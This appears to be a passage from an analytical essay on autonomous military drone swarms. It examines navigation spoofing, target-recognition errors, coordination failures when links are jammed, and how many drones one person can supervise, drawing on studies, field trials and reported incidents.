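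That design seems right, but it requires the software to estimate its own error correctly. A system that keeps using bad images in smoke, or places itself on the wrong part of the map, may be wrong by hundreds of metres while its estimated error is small. The design also needs a second source of position, which many small drones lack. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that interference with satellite navigation can lead to drift and geofence violations.

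Armed drones have crossed borders in this or a similar way. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian ports strayed into all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of a power station in Estonia, and the commander of the Estonian forces was fairly confident that it carried explosives. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts considered Russian jamming and spoofing a likely cause, and that flights of up to 1,000 km magnify small navigation errors. A drift of 1% over that distance would be 10 km.

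The incidents continued into the winter. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night in November. By December the Estonian government had counted 39 entries into its airspace, and six drones had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The defence minister compared this with the thousands of drones sent against Russian targets near Estonia in the same period. These figures don't give a navigation error rate, because they leave out drones that went astray elsewhere and Estonia has not confirmed the causes, which could include mistakes in setting the routes.

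### Jamming, spoofing and the Hong Kong drone show

Jamming can bring down a drone even though the drone can usually detect it. In 2018, 46 of the 100 drones in a light show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour fell when something disrupted their GPS reception. An initial police investigation ruled out hacking, according to South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*. The damage cost at least HK$1 million, about US$127,500.

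The Tourism Board's director said in the South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming that caused 46 drones* that the drones had technology to return them to their starting point, but the interference was so strong that many dropped. The founder of a Hong Kong drone association gave a slightly different explanation, saying the drones came down on the water when they detected the interruption. On his account, the drones detected the problem but ended up in the harbour because landing is a bad response over water. A return-home programme wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the drones would still have needed to know their position.

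Everyone could see that something had gone wrong, but under spoofing the same drones might have moved across the harbour while their software showed them in perfect formation.

Small false offsets are especially hard to detect because they look like ordinary GPS error, as Yao and colleagues point out. A drone can compare the satellite position with an estimate from its cameras and inertial sensors, but the comparison becomes less useful as that estimate drifts. At 1% drift, the estimate could be off by 120 m after 12 km, so a disagreement of 100 m could mean either a false signal or normal drift. If the software accepts the satellite signal, it will replace a fairly good estimate with a false one. It may also reduce its estimated error to a few metres, since satellite positions are normally that precise. A geofence margin that grows with the estimated error would then shrink while the drone's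 position estimate is wrong.

### Mistaking one thing for another

A recognition program learns from thousands of labelled pictures. It then draws boxes around the objects in a new picture and gives each one a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. The score depends on how well the object matches patterns from the training pictures, so the software can give a decoy a high score. Auterion's drones struck inflatable tanks in Florida in January 2026 because these made convenient targets, which is also why armies use them as decoys. A thermal camera may help, since rubber doesn't heat up like an engine, but a decoy can contain a heater.

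Camouflage has the opposite effect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a program on photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged ones. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for missed objects, false alarms, wrong labels and badly placed boxes, so it isn't the percentage of correct identifications. Foliage lowered the score to 54.1 and netting to 60.4.

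These were mostly close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The difficulty was telling vehicle types apart. The camouflaged vehicles included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, a distinction that matters greatly to an army that operates Leopards. Training on artificially camouflaged pictures raised the score to 69.9, which helps against camouflage the developers anticipated.

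Recognition programs can do worse in unfamiliar conditions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available programs on 3,316 new images from military sites in France and Norway, some of them snowy. The best program scored only about 30 on the same kind of scale. Small objects seen from the air, which are what an attack drone looks for, were the hardest. The programs had learned from civilian pictures, so software trained for an army should do better. But the test was easier than a real mission in one important way, because the programs only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", and both buses and tanks counted as vehicles.

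Both are laboratory results, although they use real photographs. Field evidence consists mostly of individual cases. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In the Pentagon's June 2026 trials, software proposed civilian pickups as targets, which suggests a more worrying kind of error.

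CSIS is more optimistic. It reports that the software can recognise targets at up to 2 km in ideal conditions and can defeat decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. It also says the software needs constant updates from the battlefield as the enemy changes its methods. Both claims could be true if the software recognises the decoys it was trained on but not newer ones. A drone that has lost contact can't receive an update, but that hardly matters on an hour-long flight. It matters more whether the enemy has changed its camouflage since the last update.

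### When position and recognition are both wrong

Recognition errors become much more serious when drones drift outside the area an officer chose, because that choice does much to limit how many civilian vehicles are mistaken for tanks. Suppose the software flags 90% of tanks and mistakenly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. In a chosen area with ten tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, it will flag on average nine tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about one flagged vehicle in 46 is civilian. If the drones drift over a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles and no tanks, the software will flag about ten vehicles with the same error rates, all of them civilian.

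Errors in a drone's estimated position also make the coordinates it reports for targets less accurate. In a scenario published by the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett imagines reconnaissance drones that lose contact with their operators because of jamming. They search areas chosen in advance, compare what they see with a list of targets and calculate each target's coordinates from their own estimated position. Then they fly back until they can send the coordinates to people who may fire on the targets. If a drone's position is off by 120 m and its heading by five degrees, the coordinates for a target one kilometre away could be wrong by about 200 m. The person receiving the report gets a target label and coordinates, either of which could be wrong. Corbett adds that nobody has yet done the research needed to combine satellite-free positioning with target recognition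 in this way.

The two kinds of error also tend to happen together. A cheap drone may use one camera for both navigation and recognition, so smoke, fog or ice on the lens can spoil both at once. If the two failed independently, each once in 100 flights, they would fail together only once in 10,000. Cold weather doesn't always hurt both, since thermal cameras pick out human bodies more easily in winter, according to Wojazer and Vermaak. But body heat doesn't distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

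The Russian drone that hit a wall and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 used images both to navigate and to recognise targets. Kramer quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, as saying that the drone was trained in virtual reality. The published evidence doesn't establish whether navigation, recognition or steering failed.

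## How does a swarm coordinate when its own links fail?

Drones in a swarm have to stay out of each other's way, agree on what they have detected and divide up the targets. Flocking rules keep the drones together without colliding, repeated averaging gives them a common estimate of something like a target's position, and auctions decide which drone goes where. All three methods usually rely on the inter-drone radio link, which an enemy can also jam. Flocking needs the least communication, so it is usually the last to fail.

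### Flocking

Reynolds (1987) devised his three flocking rules in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path. A drone can follow them by repeating a short calculation many times a second. It collects the positions and velocities of nearby drones, by radio or with its cameras, and turns them into three arrows. In Lawlor's *Boids*, one arrow points away from any neighbour that is too close, one shifts the drone's velocity towards the neighbours' average, and one points towards the neighbours' average position. The drone gives some arrows more weight than others, adds them up, and steers accordingly. On a mission it also needs an arrow towards the destination and one away from obstacles.

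These rules work well when communication is poor because no drone needs data from the whole swarm. If one neighbour's signal disappears, the averages shift a little. If jamming cuts the flock in half, each half flies on as a smaller flock. But the rules include no check for whether half the swarm is missing and no method for choosing targets.

### Averaging

Suppose four drones in a line estimate how far along a road a tank is, and get 100, 120, 140 and 200 metres. Each can communicate only with the drones next to it. In every round, each drone moves its estimate a third of the way towards each neighbour's estimate:

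new xᵢ = xᵢ + ⅓ Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over the neighbours j.

The third drone, for example, goes from 140 to about 153. Each exchange raises one drone's estimate by as much as it lowers its neighbour's, so the average stays at 140 and all four estimates converge on it. If jamming cuts the link between the second and third drones, one pair settles on 110 and the other on 170. The drones in each pair agree with each other and can't tell from their data that the other pair has a different answer.

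Ren and Atkins argue that a team can cooperate only if its members' copies of the shared data become sufficiently alike. How long this takes depends on who can communicate with whom. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) sets out the theory, including the effects of failed links and delays. The key number is the network's algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records the links. The higher it is, the faster the copies converge. It falls to zero when the network breaks into separate pieces.

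If each of 60 drones can reach every other, they can all calculate the average of their estimates in one round. If they form a ring and each reaches only its two nearest neighbours, it can take about 1,260 rounds to cut a disagreement to 1% of its original size, or about two minutes at ten rounds a second. Losing one link turns the ring into a line and raises this to about 5,000 rounds, or more than eight minutes, in which a drone at 20 metres per second flies 10 km. Losing a second link splits the swarm, and the two parts no longer converge on a common answer. The drones could instead forward everyone's original estimate, which would cross the whole line in 59 steps, but this requires longer messages and doesn't help after a split.

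The placement of links also matters. In *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks*, Olfati-Saber found that replacing some of a regular network's short links with links between distant members, without adding any, could raise its algebraic connectivity by a factor of 1,000 or more. Jamming tends to remove those long links first, because a distant drone's signal is weaker when it arrives.

### Auctions

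Many swarms assign targets by auction, because robots can't average a choice between attacking tank A and attacking tank B. In the simplest version that Lott and Honary (2026) test in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, every robot keeps a table of the highest bid so far for each target and which robot made it. Closer robots bid higher. A robot picks the best target on which it can beat the recorded bid, enters itself as the winner and broadcasts the change. If it later receives a higher bid for that target, it corrects its table, gives up the target and bids for another.

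Suppose drone 1 is 300 m from tank A and 500 m from tank B, while drone 2 is 200 m from A and 600 m from B. Both bid for A. Drone 2 wins, so drone 1 takes B. But if drone 2's message doesn't reach drone 1, drone 1 still records itself as the winner of A, so both drones attack A and neither attacks B.

More elaborate auctions let each robot bid for a sequence of targets. A robot that loses one target must also release the later ones, because their value depended on the route. Lott and Honary simulated this with four robots and ten targets. With perfect communication, the robots settled on a plan that covered every target exactly once in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, they reached such a plan in 35 trials and kept it in only nine.

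In one method, each robot calculates the whole assignment by itself, without bidding. This succeeded in all 100 trials because every robot began with the same list of targets and starting positions. Robots with different lists would calculate different assignments.

Lost messages did less harm in simulations where the robots were already moving and could keep changing their plans. With the best method, the longest route any robot travelled grew by only about 11% when 40% of messages were lost. The robots eventually reached every target, but they sometimes went to targets that another robot had already visited. Across the degraded conditions, one method averaged 1.2 of these repeat visits per mission and another averaged 3.4. A repeat visit uses some of a survey robot's battery, but if the robot were an armed drone, it could mean a second attack.

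### Sixty drones with three target lists

Suppose a brigade launches 60 drones against a radar, a rocket launcher and a command vehicle. Each target needs four drones, and the rest are in reserve. The drones have finished the auctions for the launcher and the command vehicle, but not the one for the radar, when jamming splits the swarm into western, central and eastern groups of 20. The officer in charge can reach only the western group.

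Each of the three groups finishes the radar auction separately and picks four of its own drones. The western group's drones destroy the radar. The other two groups receive no report of this and attack what is left. The swarm therefore uses 12 drones when four were enough, and the third attack may hit medics who have come to the site.

The launcher escapes because its auction had already ended. Four drones now in the eastern group won it, and air defences shoot them down. The remaining eastern drones are too far away to replace them. The central group has drones close by, but its table still lists the four lost drones as the winners, so it does not send any of its own.

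Meanwhile, the officer learns that friendly infantry have captured the command vehicle and withdraws the order to attack it. The western group removes the vehicle from its target list. But the four drones assigned to the vehicle are in the central group, which never receives the new order, so they attack it.

Just before the second attack on the radar, the three lists look like this:

| Group | Radar | Rocket launcher | Command vehicle |
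|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Destroyed | Assigned to four eastern drones | Order withdrawn |
| Central | Assigned to four central drones | Assigned to four eastern drones | Assigned to four central drones |
| Eastern | Assigned to four eastern drones | Winners lost, no replacement in range | Assigned to four central drones |

The brigade could avoid missing the launcher by setting a time limit, so that the central group reassigns the target if it hears nothing from the winners for, say, two minutes. But the same rule would send extra drones against targets that another group had already destroyed, because silence could mean either that the attack failed or that the group couldn't report its success. While the groups are out of contact, designers can mostly only reduce missed targets by accepting more repeated attacks, or vice versa.

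The drones could avoid some repeated attacks by checking a target when they arrive. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated rescue drones that abandon a delivery if they arrive and find that another drone has already completed it. An attack drone would have to tell a wrecked radar from a working one, which is a harder recognition problem.

Liu and Zhang's drones could communicate over only 250 m, so they spent much of their time in separate groups. With ten drones and 30 deliveries, a plan fixed at the start completed about 60% of the achievable deliveries. Letting the drones negotiate again in flight raised this to 73%, and Liu and Zhang's own method reached 79%. With full communication, the original planning method reached 84%. Another method, designed to maximize deliveries by a fully connected team, fell from 90%, the highest of the methods tested, to 25%, the lowest, when communication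 was limited.

Liu and Zhang also made each drone favour tasks near its starting point. Without this preference, wasted flying rose by 26.5%, because separated drones headed for the same distant tasks. An army could similarly assign each part of a swarm its own area. This would make a split less harmful but make it harder to concentrate drones where they are needed.

Groups that regain contact need rules for merging their lists. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes an Australian team's robots in an underground contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robots bid for tasks and often lost contact, so the team had to write rules for bringing them back into agreement about every task. In the 60-drone example, a majority vote would restore the withdrawn order by 40 drones to 20. Numbering the orders prevents this by letting the newest one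 replace the others, regardless of how many drones hold them.

Merging can also cause tasks to change hands repeatedly. In Liu and Zhang's simulations, tasks changed hands a median of 660 times per run with a standard auction and 19 times with their method. The standard auction's count is inflated because a drone that loses one task releases several. Their method locks a task once a drone is on its final approach. On an armed drone, the lock would need an exception for abort orders.

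### Why confirmations can't make both sides certain

The officer wants to know whether the central group has received the withdrawal. The drones could send a confirmation, but they wouldn't know whether it had arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two separated generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes an attack at dawn, but can't safely attack without knowing that the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation, but can't safely attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived.

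Sending more confirmations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. The receiver must then attack either way too, so the exchange would work without that message. The same argument applies to each remaining message in turn, until the generals have to agree on a time without communicating at all, which is impossible.

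The proof rules out certainty but not high confidence. If each copy of a message has an even chance of arriving, independent of the others, at least one of ten copies will get through 99.9% of the time. But a jammer that blocks the first copy will probably block the next nine too.

Designers can still choose which error a lost message causes. If drones may attack only after receiving a fresh confirmation, losing it causes a missed target instead of an attack that nobody wants any more.

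### Keeping the links open

An antenna can have a direction, called a null, in which it picks up almost nothing. Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, simulated four drones that used nulls to suppress a jammer's signal and changed formation to keep their own links working. In fixed formations, optimising the antenna directions improved their measure of link quality by 112% to 210,000% over pointing every null at the jammer. The largest percentages probably mean that some links were barely working to begin with. When the drones could also move, pointing the nulls at the jammer and optimising only the drones' positions worked at least as well and took much less computing.

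*Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) takes a similar approach but also adjusts the route messages follow through the swarm. In both cases, the best formation for the radio may not be best for searching or attacking.

Relay drones can connect groups that are too far apart to communicate directly, but losing one may split the swarm. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of swarms that mix different kinds of vehicle, favours high-flying, long-endurance drones as dedicated relays. It also cites an experiment in which drones trained under simulated jamming had a 40% higher mission success rate than drones using traditional protocols.

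Drones could communicate by light instead of radio. The Hoover Institution describes optical links as much harder to jam or intercept because their beams are narrow, but says that drone-to-drone links are still at an early stage. A simpler option is for one expensive drone to control many cheap ones that have only optical receivers. This could be ready sooner, but the cheap drones couldn't confirm that they had received orders, and the enemy could end the group's coordination by shooting down the controller.

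### Coordinating by sight

Drones can also coordinate by watching one another. Russia's V2Us reportedly do this using coloured wings that show their order of attack. According to The Straits Times, if the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, also works through targets in order of priority when a crew fires several at once.

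A V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead may take that drone's target, and the drones behind it may each move up one target as well. Suppose five drones are attacking five targets and smoke hides the second drone from the third. If the third drone's software treats the second as lost, it attacks the second target. The fourth drone then moves up to the third target and the fifth drone to the fourth. Even without jamming, two drones hit the second target and none hits the fifth.

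The evidence for the V2U's scheme is thin. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays an account by Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian drone expert, of an attack by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. The drones apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. They formed a circle before diving, and the colours helped them recognise one another and stay in formation. In this account the colours don't rank the targets, though they could serve both purposes. Ukraine's military intelligence did not address swarming in its findings on the drone, published that June.

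CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* strengthens the case that later V2Us coordinate by sight. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no external communication system. According to CSIS, six or seven drones can fly together at staggered heights that keep them in view of one another, and if air defences shoot one down, the rest take evasive action and regroup. CSIS says it inferred the role of the wing markings from images and observed behaviour. The drones at Velykyi Burluk may still have had modems, so they could have communicated by radio, or a person could have been involved.

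*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) tests a swarm designed to work without satellite navigation or messages between drones. The swarm circles a moving ground vehicle and intercepts any drone that attacks it. Each defender needs only the relative positions of the vehicle, the drone ahead of it in the circle and the drone behind. It speeds up if the drone behind is too close and slows down if the drone ahead is too close. Three drones therefore settle about 120 degrees apart, and if one drops out, the other two move to opposite sides of the circle. A Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement, reduces the effect of noise.

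The experiment used three small Crazyflie quadcopters as defenders, a fourth as the attacker, and a ground robot that a person drove at up to 0.36 metres per second. The defenders estimated the robot's position with a typical error of about 3.5 cm. While circling the robot, their spacing was less regular, with gaps between 60 and 180 degrees, but they stayed at least half a metre apart. When the attacker came within 3.5 m, they flew to it and surrounded it. When it came within a metre of the robot, they closed in to ram the attacker, but landed just before touching it to avoid damage.

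The test was easier than a battlefield. The quadcopters were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system in the room measured the relative positions, and Silveria and colleagues added artificial noise to the measurements. They also assumed that every drone always had a clear view in all directions. The results show that the control rule works with good measurements, but not that a drone could get such measurements with its own cameras in smoke or behind trees. The defenders also didn't have to tell a friendly drone from a hostile one, because the attacker was the only other drone in the test.

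*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* describes swarms that don't communicate as immune to jamming but less efficient at coordinating. That seems right for a simple task like spacing drones around a circle, but a drone probably couldn't easily use its position or the colour of its wings to tell the others that an order has been withdrawn.

### When one drone is wrong

Coordination methods generally rely on drones sending each other truthful and roughly correct data. In the averaging example, suppose the fourth drone has a fault that keeps its estimate at 200 metres. The others keep adjusting their estimates towards their neighbours' and eventually settle on 200 too. In an auction, a drone that overestimates its remaining battery may win targets it can't reach, and the others will leave those targets to it.

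Fault-tolerant consensus is meant to keep working drones in agreement even if others fail in arbitrary ways, including by sending contradictory messages. Suppose drone A receives an order but, because it is faulty, sends B an order to attack and C an order to wait. B queries C, which reports that its order was to wait. B can't tell whether A sent conflicting orders or C misreported its own. With a fourth drone, the three that receive A's messages can compare them and follow the majority. In the classic setting, tolerating f faulty drones requires at least 3f+1 drones in total.

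By that rule, a swarm of 60 can tolerate 19 faulty drones, and a separated group of 20 only six. The classic setting also assumes that every member can reach every other and that messages arrive within a known time, which jamming prevents. Many practical versions act only when more than two-thirds of the swarm's members agree. None of the three groups of 20 could reach that threshold, so they would stop making conflicting assignments but could make no new joint decisions until they regained contact.

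Fault-tolerant consensus also does not guarantee that the agreed information is true. Yao and colleagues studied swarms in which spoofing gives one drone a slightly false position. The drone reports this position to all the others without detecting the error, so they already agree on it and the consensus process has no disagreement to correct.

One drone's false position can cause another drone in the swarm to crash. If a drone appears to be drifting away, the flocking rules steer its neighbours after it to keep the formation together. This may outweigh a neighbour's obstacle avoidance. The cause is hard to trace because the drone that crashes had a correct position, while the one with the false position keeps flying.

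Yao and colleagues built two programs that search for such failures before a mission by simulating many variations of a flight. The first, originally called SwarmFuzz and now SwarmFuzzGraph, found failures in 48.8% of missions with one well-known flocking algorithm but in none with another. Its successor, SwarmFuzzBinary, found them in 60.2% of missions with the first algorithm and 86.5% with the second, which had looked safe only because the earlier tool missed its weaknesses.

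The first algorithm prioritized formation, which let drones hit obstacles. The second prioritized avoiding collisions, so some drones stopped in front of an obstacle and others ran into the stopped drones. Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were denser. With a false offset of 5 m, SwarmFuzzBinary found failures in the first algorithm in 28% of missions with five drones and 83% of missions with 15.

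These percentages count the missions in which a program searching for a failure found one, so they don't measure the chance that spoofing would bring down a real swarm. The simulated attacker knew the swarm's route and algorithm, and the simulations left out wind and other disturbances. Yao and colleagues recommend testing each swarm's settings against sensor errors and checking satellite positions against other sensors, though small offsets are hard to catch this way.

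### Surviving losses

Supporters of distributed swarms can reply that a force that depends on one controller fails if the enemy destroys or jams it, while a distributed swarm can lose any single drone and continue. In Silveria and colleagues' design, the remaining drones even out their spacing by themselves. In Lott and Honary's simulations, the robots still finished their work when many messages were lost, though their routes were slightly longer.

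This is a good argument about whether the swarm can keep operating, though it is weaker when many drones lose contact at once, because the survivors may be working from different lists. It is weaker still as an argument about control. In the 60-drone example, central control would probably have left 40 drones without instructions when the jamming started. The radar would still have been destroyed if the controller was in contact with the western group, and the launcher would still have escaped. But if the drones were programmed to hold fire when they lost their link, no drone would have attacked the captured command vehicle.

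## How many machines can one person supervise?

An officer with a working link to every drone may still fail to stop a bad attack because there are too many drones to watch. Engineers call the number of robots one person can manage the "fan-out". It depends on how long each robot can operate without attention, how much attention it then needs, and how well it must perform.

### Fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) sets out the usual estimate, which uses two averages. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best.

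fan-out ≈ (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, its operator has time for three other robots like it in between, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is four.

The formula gives an upper limit for identical, independent robots, where "independent" means that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. Drones in a swarm meet neither condition, because they take over one another's targets and follow one another off course. The number of drones one person can supervise could be higher than the formula gives, since an order to a group of 20 may take no longer than an order to one. It could also be lower, since one drone's error may leave the operator with 20 drones to correct.

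The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise, even when the robots are independent. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into finding the robot that needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Finding the right robot takes longer when there are more of them. Suppose each drone needs 15 seconds of attention every ten minutes, so that one person could manage 40. If every drone adds a quarter of a second to each search, the limit falls to 27.

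People also step in earlier than they need to. Olsen and Wood's users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave robots they didn't trust short, easy goals. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated the number of robots people managed.

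What counts as acceptable performance matters at least as much. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but may make it worse at its job. An attack drone might fly safely for an hour without help but propose a civilian pickup truck as a target in the first minute. One person could then supervise the flying of many such drones, but the target choices of only a few.

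### A hundred drones proposing targets

Suppose 100 drones are searching for tanks and each proposes a target every ten minutes. An officer needs 15 seconds to look at the picture, check the map and decide. Ten proposals arrive every minute, but one officer can review only four, so the queue grows by six a minute. After ten minutes, 60 proposals are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes, during which a tank moving at 20 km/h travels 5 km.

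The brigade could assign more reviewers. Two and a half would be enough if proposals arrived evenly and no one paused. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 21 seconds with three reviewers and three seconds with four.

Jamming makes the queue much worse. If the command link fails for five minutes while the drones keep searching, 50 proposals arrive together when it returns. Three reviewers can handle 12 proposals a minute, but ten new ones still arrive each minute, so they need 25 minutes to catch up. Four reviewers need about eight minutes. A brigade with just enough reviewers for normal conditions has too few after even a short interruption.

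A single officer could instead approve targets in groups. If the software presents ten vehicles together as one column, the officer makes only one decision each minute. But if that decision still takes 15 seconds, the officer spends an average of only 1.5 seconds on each vehicle.

The officer could also spend just six seconds on each proposal. Suppose 5% of the proposed targets are civilian vehicles, and the officer catches 90% of them in 15-second reviews but only 60% in six-second reviews. An hour's 600 proposals would include 30 civilian vehicles. The officer would wrongly approve three of them with the longer reviews and 12 with the shorter ones. These percentages are invented, but with this many proposals, even a small loss of accuracy leads to several more wrong approvals.

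### DARPA's field experiments

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise 100 robots comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms of ground vehicles and drones in mock towns at US Army training sites. One team designed its swarm so that a single operator could supervise up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system and its final test, which was meant to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

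In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the first team's commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town with the vehicles moving through it. The team had prepared most of the mission plan beforehand. To add to it, the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software usually picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras.

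Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these measurements into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3% of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) were in that range.

The overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods. When DARPA's guests came to watch, the commander had to launch as many vehicles as possible at once, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the commander was trying to direct just 30 simulated vehicles while the team struggled with a failing communications network. This single episode is weak evidence that a bad link can burden a commander more than a large swarm does.

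The scores are rough. They come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues took the figure for visual workload from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter often failed. Stress probably made some scores too high, since it raises heart rate and breathing. If the visual task was demanding, the true workload could also have been higher than the model's figure.

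The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. During the shift with the guests, the commander used 103 different real and simulated vehicles over two hours, and many dropped out along the way. On another day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at the same time, but these were simulated. In the largest shift, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles available, two commanders divided the area between them. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander what to do next.

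The robots only simulated attacks. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians and explosives. A robot read the number on a tag and looked up its meaning, then "attacked" by sending a Bluetooth signal from close by. The robots didn't have to recognize real objects, and the commander didn't have to check their identifications. The commander also didn't watch live video, which had been of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the network could carry few of them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable recognition system could increase the workload.

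Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers the question with "Absolutely". Adams was more careful in The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, calling the work a first step and not "a final solution". The experiment is good evidence that a well-trained person can send 100 robots to survey buildings. But it didn't include the 15-second reviews in the tank example, and a low workload score doesn't measure how well a commander would judge a proposed attack.

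### Ratios reported in 2025 and 2026

More recent armed systems have involved far fewer drones per person, partly because the person did more for each drone.

| Case | Ratio | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Typical strike by a small piloted drone, according to CSIS in 2026 | Three to six people for one drone | Flew it, found the target and attacked |
| Swarmer in Ukraine, first success reported in September 2025 | One person, three drones | Found and chose the target |
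| Auterion's live strike in Florida, January 2026 | One person, three drones | Chose three targets |
| Auterion's demonstration in Maryland, reported in August 2026 | One person, five drones | Chose five points on one tank |

Having one person control several drones, when each drone used to need several people, is a big change for an army short of pilots. But the small swarms don't show how many drones one person can supervise at most, because Swarmer and Auterion were demonstrating their systems and didn't look for the point at which an operator failed.

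Research on monitoring has used larger groups. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), pilots supervised what appear to have been groups of 10 and 24 delivery drones, and their workload scores never came near the overload threshold. Delivery drones can follow planned routes, and their supervisors don't have to decide whether to attack anything.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested 34 people with groups of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each seven-second clip, one drone disappeared and the participant had to name its colour. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit on how many drones one person can supervise impractical, because the limit depends on the task, the display and the swarm's behaviour. They were more interested in what happens when the number of drones changes.

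After the group shrank by two drones, participants tended to report a higher workload than when its size had not changed, as if they were still recovering from the larger group. The effect disappeared when the group shrank by eight or more. Accuracy hardly changed after small changes in group size, but fell when at least eight drones joined at once. Jamming could cause such a jump, because many drones may vanish from the officer's screen and then reappear together when the link returns. The participants only had to watch the drones, and commanding them as well would probably have been harder.

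### Late and incomplete pictures

An officer may be looking at old information without knowing how old it is. During OFFSET, one commander kept giving orders when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and later described this as "flying blind". A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 600 metres in half a minute.

The officer's picture of the swarm can also have gaps. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), an analysis of the problems of commanding military swarms, points out that live updates from every drone take a lot of radio capacity. Passing them through a leader saves capacity but adds delay. In the earlier example of 60 drones split by jamming, the officer's map would show current positions for 20 drones and the last known positions of the other 40. If all 60 symbols look the same, the officer may think the whole swarm is still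 under control. The OFFSET display partly addressed this problem by indicating whether a vehicle's data was up to date when the commander pointed at it.

The officer can't tell from the drones' positions alone what they will do next. A swarm in neat formation may still be agreeing on how to divide up its targets, and Verbruggen reports that people can't readily see this kind of agreement forming. Operators often judge a swarm by its shape, which can be a poor guide to how well it's working.

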